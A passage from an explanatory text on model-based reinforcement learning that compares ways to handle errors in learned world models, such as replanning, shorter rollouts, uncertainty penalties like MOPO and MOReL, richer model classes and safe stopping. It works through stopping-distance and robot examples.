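| Use a richer model class | Repairs it, if the data cover the range | No effect, or adds rivals |
| Stop | Limits harm | Limits harm |

**Replanning** takes computing time but brings in real observations sooner. If a model's position error grows by 1 centimetre per step, replanning every 5 steps instead of every 50 cuts the largest error from 50 centimetres to 5. Replanning does not change how the model compares the options, so the maze agent could replan at every step and still never try the gate.

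**Shorter rollouts** leave less time for errors to compound, and the safe horizon gives a worst-case guide to their length. But the agent then needs a value function to judge the state where the rollout ends, and that function has errors of its own. Suppose the error in the predicted rewards is 0.01h² after h steps, the value function is wrong by 2, and γ is 0.9. The worst total error is

0.01h² + 2 × 0.9ʰ

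This is 1.8 for one step, 1.4 for five, 1.7 for ten and 4.2 for twenty, so five steps is the best of these lengths. A better value function would favour shorter rollouts, and a better model would favour longer ones.

**Penalties for uncertainty** are common where an agent must learn from a fixed log. Wei and colleagues explain that the model in this setting usually stays fixed after its initial training, so something else has to stop the policy from exploiting it. Two methods from 2020 set the pattern. MOPO replaces the predicted reward r̂ with

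r̂ − λu(s, a)

where u is an estimate of the model's uncertainty and λ sets the size of the penalty. MOReL uses a threshold instead. If an ensemble disagrees too much about an action, the rollout ends there with a low reward. In 2026 *Towards Safe World Models* still gives MOPO as its representative defence against errors in dynamics.

Later evidence weakens the case for relying on such penalties. Vakalis, and Berger and colleagues, both found cases where disagreement did not reveal large errors. For the straight lines fitted to a curve, with u as their spread, λ would have to be about 300 to cover the error outside the data. A penalty that large would also subtract about 0.4 in the middle of the data, where the true values are only between 0 and 1. If an agent can still explore, penalties also discourage it from trying neglected options, so its pessimistic errors last longer.

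**Training on the model's own rollouts** made Talvitie's planner work with a model that could not represent the game exactly. It adds no evidence about untried actions. It is also harder in a random environment, because the real and predicted runs can diverge by chance. If the real robot slips and the predicted one doesn't, training the predicted run to match the real one teaches the model incorrect dynamics for both cases.

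**New data** can show which of several models is right if they include actions for which the models predict different outcomes. Error signals can help choose which actions to try. If the model class is too narrow, new data only change where the errors fall. For the straight-line model of stopping distance, adding fast trips to a log of slow ones improves predictions at high speed but worsens them at low speed. This may be worthwhile, because the robot will waste some time at low speed but is less likely to hit a wall at high speed.

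Lambert and colleagues deliberately made such a trade-off by giving more weight to data near the best path for the task. Their controller learned the cart-pole task from less data, but performance fell if the training points were too close to the path, because the controller sometimes strayed from it. The method also requires knowing the best path in advance, which engineers seldom do.

**A richer model class** can remove the error altogether. For stopping distance, the engineer could add a second term:

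distance = θ₁ × speed + θ₂ × speed²

This class contains the truth, with θ₁ = 0 and θ₂ = 1. But a log of trips at 1 metre per second shows only that θ₁ + θ₂ = 1. If neither coefficient is negative, the predicted stopping distance from 2 metres per second could be anywhere from 2 to 4 metres. The engineer also needs some trips at another speed to identify the true coefficients. Larger classes generally need more data for this reason.

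**Stopping** is the right response when the error could cause serious harm and nobody yet knows its cause. Stopping always loses work, and sometimes it is also dangerous. The warehouse robot can stand still safely, but the balancing robot falls over if its motor stops, so it needs a simple backup controller that someone has already tested on the real machine. The warehouse robot's stopping procedure should not use the model that failed, because a robot that relies on a stopping distance fitted to slow trips will brake too late at high speed.
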